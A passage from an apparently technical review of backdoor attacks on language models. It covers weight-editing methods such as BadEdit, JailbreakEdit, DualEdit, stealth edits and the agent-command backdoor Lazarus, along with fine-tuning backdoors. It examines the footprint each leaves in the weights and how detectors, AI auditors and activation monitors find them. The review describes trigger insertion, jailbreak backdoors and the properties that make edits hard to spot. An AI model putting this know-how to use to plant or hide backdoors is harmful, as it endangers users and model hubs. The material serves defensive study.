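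A made-up example has 15 trigger keys, each a vector of length one. If every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.9, so they point in nearly the same direction, the strongest direction accounts for 91% of their combined squared length. At a similarity of 0.3, it accounts for only 35%. The keys have rank 15 in both cases.

The closest measurement comes from Sun and colleagues, who found that a subject's keys in Llama3-8B-Instruct were highly similar across prompt templates. But when a template opens with the subject, as in "Alice lives in", this similarity is automatic, because the words after a token cannot affect its key. BadEdit puts the trigger at random places in a text, so different words come before it each time. The result for subjects may therefore overstate how similar a trigger's keys are.

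The rank of the formula's first term depends on the corrections as well as the keys. Suppose C is the identity matrix and two trigger keys, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), are at right angles. If both need the correction (2, −2, 0), the first term has the rows (1, 1, 0), (−1, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 0), so its rank is one. If the second key instead needs the correction (2, 0, −2), the rank is two, with singular values of about 1.73 and 1. All the poisoned examples for a classification task share one target label, which should make their corrections similar. But the editor searches for each desired value separately, and different searches can find different vectors that produce the same word.

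C may concentrate the update further, because its inverse weakens directions that are common in ordinary text. The part of a key that comes from the surrounding sentence probably lies mostly in those directions, while a rare trigger word adds less common ones. The rows of the update would then give more weight to what the trigger's keys share.

A BadEdit update plausibly has a few strong directions that carry the trigger's effect, and weaker ones that come from context and from the clean examples, but no measurement confirms this. Li and colleagues give no singular values, rank or norm for any of their edits, and neither do two later studies that repeated the attack. Youssef and colleagues analysed singular values, but for ordinary ROME edits.

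The update's rows also contain information about which word is the trigger. Sun and colleagues show that multiplying a MEMIT update by C gives a matrix whose rows are combinations of the edited keys. They treated this as a privacy risk, because editing a model to delete personal data may reveal whose data it was. They recovered over 99% of the edited subjects in Llama3-8B-Instruct using the original and edited weights, C and a list of candidate names. The same algebra applies to BadEdit, because both terms of its update use the same C. The method works best in the lowest edited layer, where the edit has not yet altered the keys, so a defender can reproduce them with the base model. But Sun and colleagues did not test triggers. BadEdit's clean examples would add directions unrelated to the trigger, and the trigger would have to be among the candidates.

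### What the 2024 experiments measured

Li and colleagues ran their main experiments on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, with four tasks: SST-2, AGNews (sorting news stories into four topics), CounterFact prompts about people's native languages, and ConvSent (giving an opinion on a topic). The table shows how often the trigger produced the attacker's output right after the edit and again after further training on clean data. For SST-2 and AGNews, that training used each task's full clean training set. For the other two tasks, it was instruction tuning on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers.

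| Task | Attacker's output | GPT2-XL, after edit | GPT2-XL, after clean training | GPT-J, after edit | GPT-J, after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | "Negative" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.34% |
| AGNews | "Sports" | 99.95% | 99.91% | 100% | 85.13% |
| CounterFact | "Hungarian" | 99.84% | 99.92% | 99.97% | 99.85% |
| ConvSent | A negative opinion | 96.40% | 82.50% | 96.92% | 84.39% |

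The attack success rate on SST-2 was 0% for both unedited models, but GPT2-XL classified only 57.80% of the reviews correctly, so it must have labeled some of them negative without any backdoor. The measure therefore appears to exclude inputs that already receive the target label, which makes the 100% success rate more convincing.

BadEdit barely changed accuracy on clean inputs. On SST-2, GPT2-XL scored 57.80% both before and after the edit, and GPT-J went from 64.22% to 64.33%. These scores are not far above chance, so they leave little room for accuracy to fall. The results with a few worked examples in the prompt are more informative, and they were also stable, going from 86.12% to 86.08% for GPT2-XL and from 92.66% to 92.55% for GPT-J. On CoQA, an unrelated question-answering test, exact matches fell by 0.2 points for GPT2-XL and 0.1 for GPT-J.

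The backdoor depended partly on the exact wording of the answer. When Li and colleagues changed the negative label in the prompt from "Negative" to "Bad", success on SST-2 fell to 61.49% in GPT2-XL and 58.33% in GPT-J. Rewording the rest of the prompt lowered success by only about seven points. The edit therefore seems to promote a particular output word more than a negative judgement, which is expected because it is calculated by searching for values that make that word likely.

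### Is the comparison with trained backdoors fair?

Li and colleagues compared BadEdit with three ways of planting a backdoor by training. BadNet fine-tunes the whole model on poisoned examples. Layer-wise weight poisoning trains only the first few layers. Logit anchoring trains the whole model but keeps its outputs close to those of a clean one. In the main comparison, every method used the same 15 examples as BadEdit, which favors editing over training. In a second comparison, the training methods used all 67,349 SST-2 training examples, half of them poisoned.

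| Model | Method | SST-2 success, 15 examples | Same model after clean fine-tuning | SST-2 success, full data | CoQA exact match, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | BadNet | 73.65% | 22.17% | 99.29% | 31.60% |
| GPT2-XL | Layer-wise poisoning | 91.21% | 4.78% | 99.76% | 37.90% |
| GPT2-XL | Logit anchoring | 54.68% | 29.26% | 99.79% | 33.40% |
| GPT2-XL | BadEdit | 100% | 100% | not applicable | 44.30% (15 examples) |
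| GPT-J | BadNet | 95.02% | 0.00% | 99.52% | 40.20% |
| GPT-J | Layer-wise poisoning | 67.88% | 1.26% | 99.11% | 41.40% |
| GPT-J | Logit anchoring | 90.13% | 43.71% | 100% | 44.10% |
| GPT-J | BadEdit | 100% | 89.34% | not applicable | 55.50% (15 examples) |

With enough data, all the trained backdoors worked about as well as BadEdit, but they had larger side effects. BadEdit barely changed the models' CoQA scores, which were 44.50% and 55.60% before editing, while the trained methods lowered them by between 6 and 16 points. Some of that loss probably has nothing to do with the backdoor, because training a general model on thousands of one-word sentiment answers can damage its other skills even when the data are clean. Li and colleagues did not include a model trained on the clean reviews alone for comparison.

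The survival figures have a similar limitation. They come from backdoors planted with 15 examples, and some of those backdoors were weak to begin with. Li and colleagues did not test whether the full-data backdoors survived clean fine-tuning, so their results do not show that edited backdoors last longer than well-trained ones.

### Why clean fine-tuning can leave the trigger working

BadEdit's trigger survived fine-tuning even though every weight in the model was updated over three passes through the clean data. In ordinary gradient descent, each training token changes an output matrix by a column vector multiplied by that token's key. The clean reviews do not contain the trigger, so they change the matrix's response to it only as far as the trigger's keys overlap with those of other words. Li and colleagues chose rare words as triggers partly for this reason. This explanation is only approximate,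 because they used an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight, and fine-tuning also changes the layers before and after the edited ones.

Although the behaviour survives fine-tuning, the footprint may be harder to see afterwards, because subtracting the base weights then gives the edit mixed with the changes from fine-tuning. Li and colleagues did not compare the weights, either before or after fine-tuning.

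### How far the claim of stealth goes

The evidence for BadEdit's stealth is mostly behavioural. Li and colleagues argue that users would struggle to notice the backdoor because the edited model performs normally on clean inputs, and their benchmark results support this for the tasks they tested.

The BadEdit paper also considers two kinds of defence, the clean fine-tuning described above and methods that search a training set for poisoned examples. The search methods cannot work against the attack because the attacker does not poison any public dataset. That reasoning does not apply to defences that examine the model itself. The experiments did not compare the edited weights with the base weights, search for unusual singular values or try to reconstruct the trigger.

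Li and colleagues report that edits to GPT2-XL succeeded in nearly 100% of cases anywhere between layers 15 and 35, and they say this choice of layers makes the attack stealthier. That is true against a defender without the base model, who has more matrices to examine. But the choice makes almost no difference to a defender who has the base model, because subtracting all 48 of its output matrices from the edited ones is hardly more work than subtracting three.

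### Results on newer models

In the original study, BadEdit also worked on Falcon-7B, LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B, with success rates between 91.59% and 100%. Li and colleagues edited two layers in these models instead of three. Later attempts on other models have been much less successful.

A different group (Li, Liu and colleagues) repeated the attack for their 2026 survey of fine-tuning security, again editing two layers. They counted only inputs that the model classified correctly without the trigger and that did not already have the target label.

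| Model | Layers in model | SST-2 success | SST-2 clean accuracy | AGNews success | AGNews clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 20.7% | 61.7% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 1.7% | 49.9% | 40.0% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 10.9% | 81.9% | 0.0% | 51.5% |

Several of the accuracies are close to chance, which is 50% on SST-2 and 25% on AGNews. The success rate may therefore have been computed from few inputs, so the 40% for Llama-3.2-3B is not strong evidence of a working backdoor.

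Li, Liu and colleagues suggest that newer models are deeper, so their later layers dilute an edit made to only two layers. GPT2-XL counts against this explanation, because it has 48 layers, more than any of the three newer models, and BadEdit worked almost perfectly on it. Editing two layers instead of three is not a sufficient explanation either, because two were enough in LLaMA-2. The chosen layers or examples may have suited the newer models badly, or something about the models' design or training may make them harder to edit. The experiment cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

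*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) reports higher figures. On SST-2, BadEdit succeeded on 69% of triggered inputs in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 53% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 49% in Llama-3.2-1B. After fine-tuning on clean SST-2 reviews, the rates were 48%, 54% and 53%. After another round that included programming and mathematics, they were 51%, 52% and 55%. Cui and colleagues describe the backdoor as highly persistent but limited in effect.

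The backdoor may not have been working at all. The attacker's target response was "Negative", and about half of the SST-2 test reviews are negative anyway. Cui and colleagues define success as the share of triggered inputs that yield the target response, and they do not say that they excluded reviews that the model would have labeled "Negative" without the trigger. If they did not exclude them, an accurate model with no backdoor would score about 50%, roughly where all three models ended up. The stricter measure in the 2026 survey gave 20.7% for Llama-3.2-1B on the same task, which fits this explanation.

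The footprint is no weaker on newer models, where BadEdit's results are weak. The number of keys limits the rank of the change whether or not the trigger works, so a checkpoint with a failed BadEdit backdoor would still differ from its base model by a low-rank change in each of a few neighbouring output matrices.

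## How have later editing attacks changed the trace?

BadEdit spreads its update over two or three output matrices, with up to about 30 directions in each. The later attacks whose form is known make narrower changes. Some make a single rank-one change to one output matrix, as ROME does. Others overwrite a few neurons and leave every other weight unchanged. Their developers mostly wanted backdoors that work more reliably or fire less often by accident, and neither aim makes an edit harder to find in the weights.

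Three of these attacks make a safety-trained model comply with harmful requests when the trigger is present. Chen, Zhang and Pei (2025) introduced JailbreakEdit in *Injecting Universal Jailbreak Backdoors into LLMs in Minutes*. *DualEdit* tries to improve on it, and SteerEdit followed in 2026. Two other attacks widen the range of triggers or outputs. Concept-ROT (2025) uses a concept as its trigger instead of a fixed word. *MEGen* (Qiu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) makes a triggered model add preset content to its answers while it completes an ordinary task.

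The remaining two attacks rewrite neurons. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes how to change a model's response to one chosen prompt. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents Lazarus, a backdoor for AI agents, which are language models that run commands on a computer. Blank cells in the table mean missing information, not zero.

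| Attack | Weights touched | Expected rank of each weight difference | Number of edits | Measured in the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakEdit | One MLP output matrix | 1 | One | |
| DualEdit | One MLP output matrix (layer 5) | 1 | One | |
| Concept-ROT | MLP weights | | | |
| MEGen | "A small set of local parameters" | | | |
| SteerEdit | MLP weights | | | |
| Stealth edit (in place) | One row and one column in one block | 1 | One neuron per trigger | |
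| Lazarus | Rows and columns of three matrices in the last MLP block | At most the number of edited neurons | Six or seven neurons for a fixed short command | Length, ranking and direction of neuron vectors |

### One direction in one matrix

JailbreakEdit and DualEdit both apply ROME's formula to a single output matrix. As in BadEdit, the trigger's key varies with the surrounding text, but these attacks average the keys from many prompts and insert one key-value pair, so the update has rank one regardless of the number of prompts. In Llama-2-7B, the edited matrix holds about 45 million entries, or 0.7% of the model.

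The two attacks differ in the value they insert. *DualEdit* addresses what it calls safety fallback, in which an edited model begins with "Sure" and then refuses anyway. Its value makes agreement more likely and also makes refusal words less likely. In ROME's formula, the update is a column multiplied by a row, and a new value changes only the column. With the same trigger, prompts and layer, the row would be identical for both attacks. The update has rank one in either case.

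The shape of the weight difference reveals little about how well a backdoor works. In tests on three models and three sets of harmful requests, DualEdit had a higher attack success rate than JailbreakEdit in all nine comparisons, even though their weight differences have the same form. It also did better than MEMIT, which spreads its changes over several layers, in eight of the nine. The paper reports success rates and benchmark scores but no norms or singular values for any edit.

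Less is known about the form of the edits that Concept-ROT and MEGen make. Zeng and colleagues group them as extensions of rank-one and multi-layer edits, without saying which form each one uses. Qiu and colleagues describe MEGen's changes as few and local, which covers how many weights change and where, but not the rank of the change. If MEGen links a batch of keys to its output, as BadEdit does, the batch size would limit the rank of the change in each matrix.

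### Does sparing ordinary inputs make an edit fainter?

According to Zeng and colleagues, SteerEdit limits its effect on clean inputs with a null-space constraint. Such a constraint forces the update to return exactly zero for a chosen set of existing keys, so the matrix's outputs for those keys do not change. AlphaEdit, a method for ordinary fact edits, uses the same idea.

Zeng and colleagues describe JailbreakEdit and DualEdit in the same way, but the two attacks' published formulas do not fit that description. Both formulas contain ROME's matrix C, which discourages changes to common keys but does not prevent them.

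Adding a strict constraint to the earlier two-by-two ROME example makes the update larger. The key was (0.6, 0.8), the gap between the desired and current values was (0.4, −0.8), and the update had a norm of about 0.89. If the edit must also leave the output for the key (1, 0) unchanged, the rows of the update become (0, 0.5) and (0, −1). This matrix still closes the whole gap for the edited key and returns zero for (1, 0), but its norm is about 1.12, a quarter larger than before.

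The increase is not specific to this example, because the smallest update that closes a given gap has rows that point along the edited key. A constraint that turns the rows away from the key has to lengthen them to achieve the same effect. The constraint cannot raise the update's rank. In this example it leaves half the entries at zero, though in a large matrix the zeros would rarely line up with single entries. Someone who subtracts the base model's weights would find the constrained edit at least as easily as the unconstrained one. No measurements of SteerEdit's weight changes are available, so the size of the increase in practice is unknown.

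### Stealth edits and the chance of firing by accident

A ROME or MEMIT edit shifts the output for every key that overlaps with the edited one, which Sutton and colleagues see as a basic weakness of both methods. Their stealth edits instead replace one neuron in an MLP block with a detector for the chosen prompt. The neuron's activation function returns almost zero unless the input is very close to that prompt, so the edit barely affects other inputs.

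How often such a neuron fires by accident depends on how spread out the model's internal vectors are. Sutton and colleagues measure this with a quantity called intrinsic dimension. Let x and y be the vectors that two randomly chosen prompts produce at the edited block, and let p be the probability that (x − y)·y is at least some threshold δ. The intrinsic dimension at that threshold is

n = −1 − log₂ p

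For vectors of length one, (x − y)·y is the cosine similarity of x and y minus one. With δ slightly below zero, p is therefore the probability that two random prompts point in almost the same direction. The rarer such pairs are, the higher the intrinsic dimension. If the vectors fill a d-dimensional ball evenly and δ is zero, then p is 2 to the power −(d + 1), and n equals d, as expected.

Sutton and colleagues prove that a random prompt activates the detector with a probability of at most

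2^(−(1 + n)/2)

which is the same as the square root of p. Here they take n at the threshold δ = 2θ(θ − 2), where θ sets how close to the trigger a prompt must be.

The square root has a geometric explanation. Suppose the vectors have length one and the neuron fires when the cosine similarity with the trigger is at least 1 − θ. Two random prompts that both fire it are close to the trigger, so they are also close to each other. Working out the angles gives exactly the threshold 2θ(θ − 2). If one random prompt fires the neuron with probability q, two independent ones both fire it with probability q². This cannot be larger than p, the probability that two random prompts are that close, so q is at most √p.

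The bound halves with every two extra dimensions. It is about 1 in 1,450 at an intrinsic dimension of 20 and about 1 in 1.5 million at 40. At 40, a million random prompts would activate the edit less than once on average.

A second theorem covers an attacker who picks the trigger at random, for example by adding typing errors to a sentence. The same bound then limits the chance that any one fixed test prompt activates the trigger, with n calculated from the possible triggers instead of ordinary prompts. A defender therefore gains little against such a trigger by preparing a better list of test questions in advance.

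The experiments broadly agree with the theory. Sutton and colleagues made 1,000 single edits from each of two datasets in Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba 1.4B, which has a different architecture. In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt from the dataset activated the edited neuron. The guarantees were weaker in early layers, where the intrinsic dimension was lower. The edits worked best about halfway through the models, where the intrinsic dimension was highest.

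But the bound is only as accurate as the estimate of n. Some of their estimates come from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, which make about 200 million pairs. A single close pair among them implies a bound of about 1 in 14,000, so a sample of that size cannot confirm much lower rates.

### Why rare firing does not mean a faint trace

Sutton and colleagues call stealth attacks "undetectable" in their introduction, but their argument is about testing a model with prompts. Their theorems bound how often the detector fires but don't bound the size of the change to the weights.

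How often a detector neuron fires and how large its weights are can vary independently. The neuron fires when the product of its weights and the input exceeds a threshold. Multiplying both the weights and the threshold by ten leaves the set of inputs that activate it unchanged, but makes the norm of its weight row ten times as large. A neuron that never fires in a million tests may therefore still stand out because its row has the largest norm in the matrix.

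When *DualEdit* used the word "the" as its trigger, the model often complied with harmful requests even when the trigger was not deliberately added. This made the attack easy to notice from the model's answers, although the weight change had the same rank and location as with a rare trigger.

A stealth edit should be very easy to locate by comparing the edited model with the base model. In GPT-J, the edit would change one row of the first matrix and one column of the output matrix, which together contain 8,192 numbers, about 0.0001% of the model. The rest of the weights would be identical, except possibly for a bias term.

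Sutton and colleagues also describe a version that inserts an extra block into the model instead of overwriting a neuron. This leaves the original weights unchanged but adds matrices that the base model does not have, so comparing the lists of matrices in the two files would be enough to reveal it.

### Lazarus changes a few neurons in the last block

Lazarus applies neuron rewriting to the commands that agents issue. When the trigger appears in a user's request or a tool's output, the edited model writes a fixed command. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft point out that a command of a few tokens can download and run a much longer program, so the size of the edit does not limit the damage. They credit the original idea, from February 2026, to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

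The models they edited use gated MLP blocks, which have three matrices instead of the classic two. The gate matrix and the up matrix both read the input, and the down matrix, which corresponds to the output matrix described earlier, writes the result. A neuron consists of one row of the gate matrix, one row of the up matrix and one column of the down matrix. (The one-neuron edit to Llama-3.2-1B that a language model made in Liu and colleagues' experiments has this form: its 6,144 changed parameters are three vectors of 2,048.)

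Lazarus uses about one neuron for each token of the command, all in the last MLP block. For a command of seven tokens, it replaces only 21 vectors. If each vector has 4,096 entries, as is common in models with eight billion parameters, that is about 86,000 weights, or 0.001% of the model. The weight difference of each matrix has at most seven non-zero rows or columns, so its rank is at most seven. The change is both sparse and low-rank, unlike ROME's, but its norm can be large because the new vectors may be far longer than the ones they replace.

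On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model for terminal work, editing seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the block made the model predict the full command in 98.6% to 100% of triggered cases on recorded tasks. When the model generated text freely, the rates were 98.9% for triggers in requests and 98.7% for triggers that appeared during the task. The paper's headline figure of no accidental firing comes from the recorded tasks. In free generation, the backdoor meant for triggers during the task also fired in about 3 of 2,169 cases (0.14%) without the trigger.

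The edits were hard to detect with ordinary benchmarks. Qwen3.6-27B completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks before editing and 37 after either of two edits. The model attempted each task only once, so chance could explain much of the difference.

The figure of fewer than ten neurons applies to one fixed command in one format, but agent programs require different command formats. To cover several of them, Zeng and colleagues edited 60 neurons in Qwen3.6-27B, and the success rate ranged from 26% to 75%, depending on the program. Defenders should therefore not expect a fixed number of altered neurons.

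### Finding Lazarus without the base model

Zeng and colleagues tested whether edited neurons stand out from their neighbours when a defender has only the suspect checkpoint. They used 103 unedited public checkpoints and 114 edited ones, with 19 edited variants for each combination of three base models (Nemotron-Terminal-8B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it) and two kinds of trigger.

Their detector calculates five numbers for the last MLP block of a checkpoint. Two of them look at the lengths of every neuron's three vectors:

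- The three-projection sum adds the logarithms of the three lengths and measures how far the total is from the median for the block.
- Rank agreement sorts the neurons by each length separately and gives a high score to a neuron that is near the top or bottom of all three lists.

In both cases, the checkpoint gets the score of its most extreme neuron. In a made-up block of 12,000 neurons, a neuron with the longest vector in all three lists has a rank agreement score of 28.2, because each list contributes the natural logarithm of 12,000. A neuron that ranks first in one list and in the middle of the other two scores 10.8.

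The other three numbers describe the neuron with the longest down column. They measure how unusual that length is, how closely its gate and up rows point in the same direction, and how closely its down column matches the direction that promotes a single output token. A neuron that forces the model to output one particular token has to push strongly in that token's direction, so it is more likely than an ordinary neuron to combine these properties.

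Zeng and colleagues support the use of lengths with a theorem. A neuron's contribution to the output is at most the product of its three vector lengths and the squared length of the input. If each token of the command has its own neuron, and the contributions are strong and independent, that product must exceed a certain minimum for every edited neuron. The guarantee weakens as the edit is spread over more neurons. It also applies to a simple cut-off on the product, not to the detector they tested.

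That detector is a logistic regression that uses the five numbers to estimate the probability that a checkpoint has been edited. Its training set had 151 checkpoints, and its test set had the other 66, of which 35 were edited and 31 were clean.

| Numbers used | Edited checkpoints flagged | Clean checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Three-projection sum | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| Rank agreement | 85.7% | 32.3% |
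| Both of these | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| Gate and up alignment | 77.1% | 12.9% |
| Token alignment | 77.1% | 9.7% |
| Length of the down column | 71.4% | 16.1% |
| These last three | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

Checking only vector lengths catches most edits but also flags about a third or more of the clean models, presumably because training also produces neurons with extreme vector lengths. Checking their direction as well removes most of those false alarms without losing any detections.

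### How far the detection rate can be trusted

In total, 32 of 35 edited checkpoints and 3 of 31 clean ones were flagged. Even if every checkpoint were an independent sample, with so few of them the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 98%, and the false-alarm rate anywhere from 2% to 26%.

The 114 edited checkpoints are far from independent. They come from three base models, with 38 from each. The training set contains 79 of them, so it must include at least three from every base model. Most of the variants for a given model and trigger differ only in how Zeng and colleagues tuned the same few neurons. The test therefore shows that the detector can recognise new variants of edits in its training set, but not how well it would work on a fourth base model, which a model hub would need to know. It would be fairer to train the detector on two of the base models and test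 it on the third.

The set also leaves out the 60-neuron edit for several command formats. The detector examines only the last block, so it would miss a stealth edit in the middle of a model, where Sutton and colleagues found these edits work best. Applying it to every block would give it many more chances to find an extreme neuron in a clean model. The comparison with output tokens might also be less useful in the middle blocks, because their output passes through more layers before it affects the next token.

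A language model suggested only two of the detector's five features, those based on all three lengths, although Zeng and colleagues describe the detector as built by an AI agent. The model had information about the attack's code when it suggested them. The other three features came from the mathematics of the attack, and without those three the false-alarm rate was 32.3%. The detector is thus a test for a known kind of edit, and its success is little evidence of how easily someone would find an unfamiliar one.

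False alarms matter more at the scale of a hub. If 10 of 10,000 uploaded checkpoints carried a Lazarus edit, the detector would, at its reported rates, correctly flag about 9 of them and mistakenly flag about 967 others. It could still help decide which models to examine more closely, but a flag alone would be weak evidence of tampering.

### Audits by AI agents

Zeng and colleagues also asked two language models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to inspect each of the 217 checkpoints. Each audit ran in a new session limited to two hours. The auditor could examine the weights and run the model, but it had no base model for comparison and no information about the trigger, the command or the location of any edit. It could judge the checkpoint tampered with or clean, or answer that it could not tell.

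| Auditor | Checkpoints | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

Astra found 73% of the edits and wrongly flagged only one clean model. In the hub example, its rates would give about 7 correct flags and 97 false ones, a much shorter list to check than the five-number detector's. But Astra never labeled a checkpoint clean, so it can't be used to rule out an edit. Opus 5.5 labeled most of the clean models correctly, but it also labeled 41% of the edited ones clean. About a third of its "clean" verdicts in this experiment were wrong.

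These audits are better evidence than the detector of what a defender could find without knowing the attack, because nobody told the auditors what to look for. But the audits cover only variants of three base models, and each auditor examined each checkpoint only once, so the results do not show how much its verdict would change if it repeated the audit.

An earlier trial with Claude Opus 5 is much less informative. Its auditor found all seven edited neurons in one Nemotron checkpoint and recovered the text of the command, but the instructions had given, as an example, the location of a neuron that turned out to be one of the seven. In a second session, on the unedited model, the auditor mistook an attention sink for tampering. Attention sinks are tokens that attract an unusual amount of attention, and ordinary models develop them during training.

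### What the footprint implies for hubs and users

Zeng and colleagues recommend that model hubs and vendors have capable AI agents audit the weights of every model they host, and that they compare each checkpoint with its stated base model. The comparison suits Lazarus well because Lazarus changes a few vectors by a large amount, while fine-tuning and quantisation (storing weights in a coarser number format) change weights broadly. Ranking neurons by how much they have changed should therefore be more useful than counting changed weights. Zeng and colleagues did not use base models for detection in their experiments, so their results do not measure how well this comparison works.

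They also want hubs to show a checkpoint's origin and audit status before users download it, to test agent platforms with deliberately backdoored models, and to state that passing an audit does not prove a model safe. They advise companies and individual users to choose official releases with a traceable history, keep passwords and important systems out of an agent's reach, log what it does, and require approval before it takes consequential actions. Several of these measures would limit the damage from a backdoor that audits missed.

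Cryptographic signatures could help trace a checkpoint's history. A publisher can sign a record of the weights and of the models they derive from, and a user can check that nobody has altered the file since. This would expose an edit made after signing, for example by someone who uploads a modified copy, but not one made by an employee before signing, which Zeng and colleagues include among the threats they consider.

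## What does a fine-tuning backdoor leave, and how does it compare?

To plant a backdoor by fine-tuning, an attacker adds the trigger and the desired output to some of the examples in a training set, then trains the model on the whole set as usual instead of calculating the new weights directly. This normally changes most of the weights, whereas the editing attacks described so far change anything from a single neuron to a few matrices. Such a broad change can still have a few strong directions, and these can be enough to recognise a backdoor or recover words connected with it.

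### Why training changes nearly every weight

In gradient descent, each training token adds a rank-one product to a weight matrix, and the row vector in that product is the matrix's input at that token. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) points out that if every training step used the same input vector, all the products would share a row and their sum would still have rank one. Training would then change the weights in much the same way as an edit.

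Real fine-tuning uses many different inputs. Zhong and Raghunathan trained some of their own backdoored models on 1,252 examples. If each example had 100 tokens, one pass through the data would add about 125,000 of these products to each matrix. The matrices they examined have a maximum rank of 4,096, so this many products would not keep the rank low. The products from the trigger are also mixed with those from the surrounding text and the clean examples.

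Training spreads the change across layers too. The error signal passes backwards through the whole network, so every matrix that the attacker leaves trainable receives updates. Common optimisers such as Adam also rescale each weight's step, so a weight with little influence on the error can move about as far as one with a lot. A weight may stay the same if its change is too small for the number format. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a total change of less than half that can disappear when someone saves the model in this format.

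### A LoRA adapter has low rank but touches most entries

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices, A and B, for each weight matrix it adapts. If the weight matrix is 4,096 × 4,096 and the chosen rank is 16, A is 16 × 4,096 and B is 4,096 × 16. Their product BA has the same dimensions as the weight matrix, but its rank is at most 16, whatever the training data contain. The publisher can release A and B as a small separate file, called an adapter, or merge them into the model by adding BA to the original weights.

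In this example, A and B together hold 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% of the 16.8 million entries in the weight matrix. But merging them into the matrix changes nearly all of those entries, for the same reason as in a ROME edit.

Rank therefore cannot reliably distinguish a merged adapter from an editing attack. A rank-16 adapter's update to a matrix even has a lower maximum rank than a BadEdit update made from 30 keys. Location is often a better guide, because people commonly attach adapters to the same kinds of matrix in every layer, while BadEdit changes the MLP output matrices of two or three neighbouring layers. But adapters can also be confined to fewer layers, and *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) trained each of its poisoned adapters in a single layer.

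### Counting changed weights

Wang and colleagues compared two models backdoored by poisoned training with three backdoored by direct edits. All five were versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has 494 million parameters. The models sorted AG News stories by topic, and a trigger word at the end of a story was meant to make them answer "Sports". All five answered "Sports" for all 1,710 triggered stories about other topics.

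| Change to the model | Compared with | Weights changed | Accuracy on clean stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean full fine-tuning | Base model | More than 99.99% | 94.79% |
| Clean LoRA | Base model | 69.16% | 95.35% |
| Poisoned full fine-tuning | Clean full fine-tune | 99.84% | 94.02% |
| Poisoned LoRA | Clean LoRA model | 96.66% | 94.86% |
| Direct edit | Base model | 0.07% | 73.40% |
| Direct edit | Clean full fine-tune | 0.02% | 94.50% |
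| Direct edit | Clean LoRA model | 0.11% | 95.16% |

At the same attack success rate, poisoned training changed hundreds or thousands of times as many weights as a direct edit to the same clean model. But clean training also changed most of the weights. A defender who finds that 99.9% of a model's weights differ from the base model can infer that someone has probably trained it, but not whether the training data were poisoned.

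The figures for clean and poisoned LoRA, 69% and 97%, use different reference models, so the gap between them is not a sign of poisoning either. The 97% figure is also unexpectedly high, because about 28% of this model's parameters are in the table that turns tokens into vectors. LoRA normally leaves that table unchanged, so it should change at most about 72% of the parameters. Wang and colleagues do not state which matrices they adapted or at what rank. They may have trained the token table as well, or a conversion between number formats may have altered it.

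The experiment covers one small model, one task and one trigger. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the direct edits after inspecting the weights, without running the target model or seeing any training examples. It did not use ROME's formula or anything like it. Four other language models attempted the same edit to the clean full fine-tune and failed, with success rates below 4%, although one changed 11.3 million weights, almost 100 times as many as Astra.

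The counts for Astra's edits therefore don't apply to editing attacks in general. A ROME edit to this model would rewrite one output matrix with about 4.4 million entries, or 0.9% of the parameters. BadEdit would rewrite three such matrices, or about 2.6%, similar to the shares it changed in older models. Both shares are far smaller than those for training, but ROME's is about 37 times that of Astra's smallest edit.

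### Strong directions in a widespread change

A count treats large and tiny changes alike, whereas singular values show how the size of the change is distributed across directions. Suppose a weight difference has one singular value of 5 and 99 others of 0.5. Its rank is 100 and it may touch every entry, but the strongest direction accounts for about half of its total squared size. Poisoned training could produce a similar pattern. The poisoned examples all link the same trigger to the same kind of response, so the weight changes they cause should partly add up.

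Four studies have used this kind of structure to detect or interpret fine-tuning backdoors. None of them tested an editing attack.

Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base model's weights from the checkpoint's for two matrices in each layer, the attention output matrix and the MLP output matrix. For each difference they keep the 20 strongest output directions, those along which the change can move the matrix's output furthest. They then run the checkpoint on ordinary conversations and measure the cosine similarity between its internal vector at every token and each direction. The lowest and highest values set the normal range, and the monitor flags any later input that produces a value outside that range.

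The monitor needs no poisoned examples or knowledge of the trigger. Zhong and Raghunathan calibrated it on 50,000 conversations from the public datasets WildChat and UltraChat, holding back a tenth to measure false alarms.

If a new conversation comes from the same source as n − 1 earlier ones, it has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum in a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance of at least one new extreme, and therefore of a false alarm, is at most 2t/n. For Llama 2 7B, the method monitors 1,160 directions and keeps separate ranges for the user's and the assistant's tokens, which doubles the limit to about 10% after 45,000 conversations. The measured rates were below 1%, probably because an unusual conversation tends to be extreme in many directions at once and because the monitor allows a small margin.

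The backdoors made Llama 2 7B comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attackers inserted them using LoRA, full fine-tuning, or reinforcement learning from poisoned human feedback. The ranges in the table cover different types of trigger, and the figures for full fine-tuning are averages for each type.

| Training method | Triggered prompts flagged | Flagged by the end of the reply | False alarms on ordinary chats |
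|---|---|---|---|
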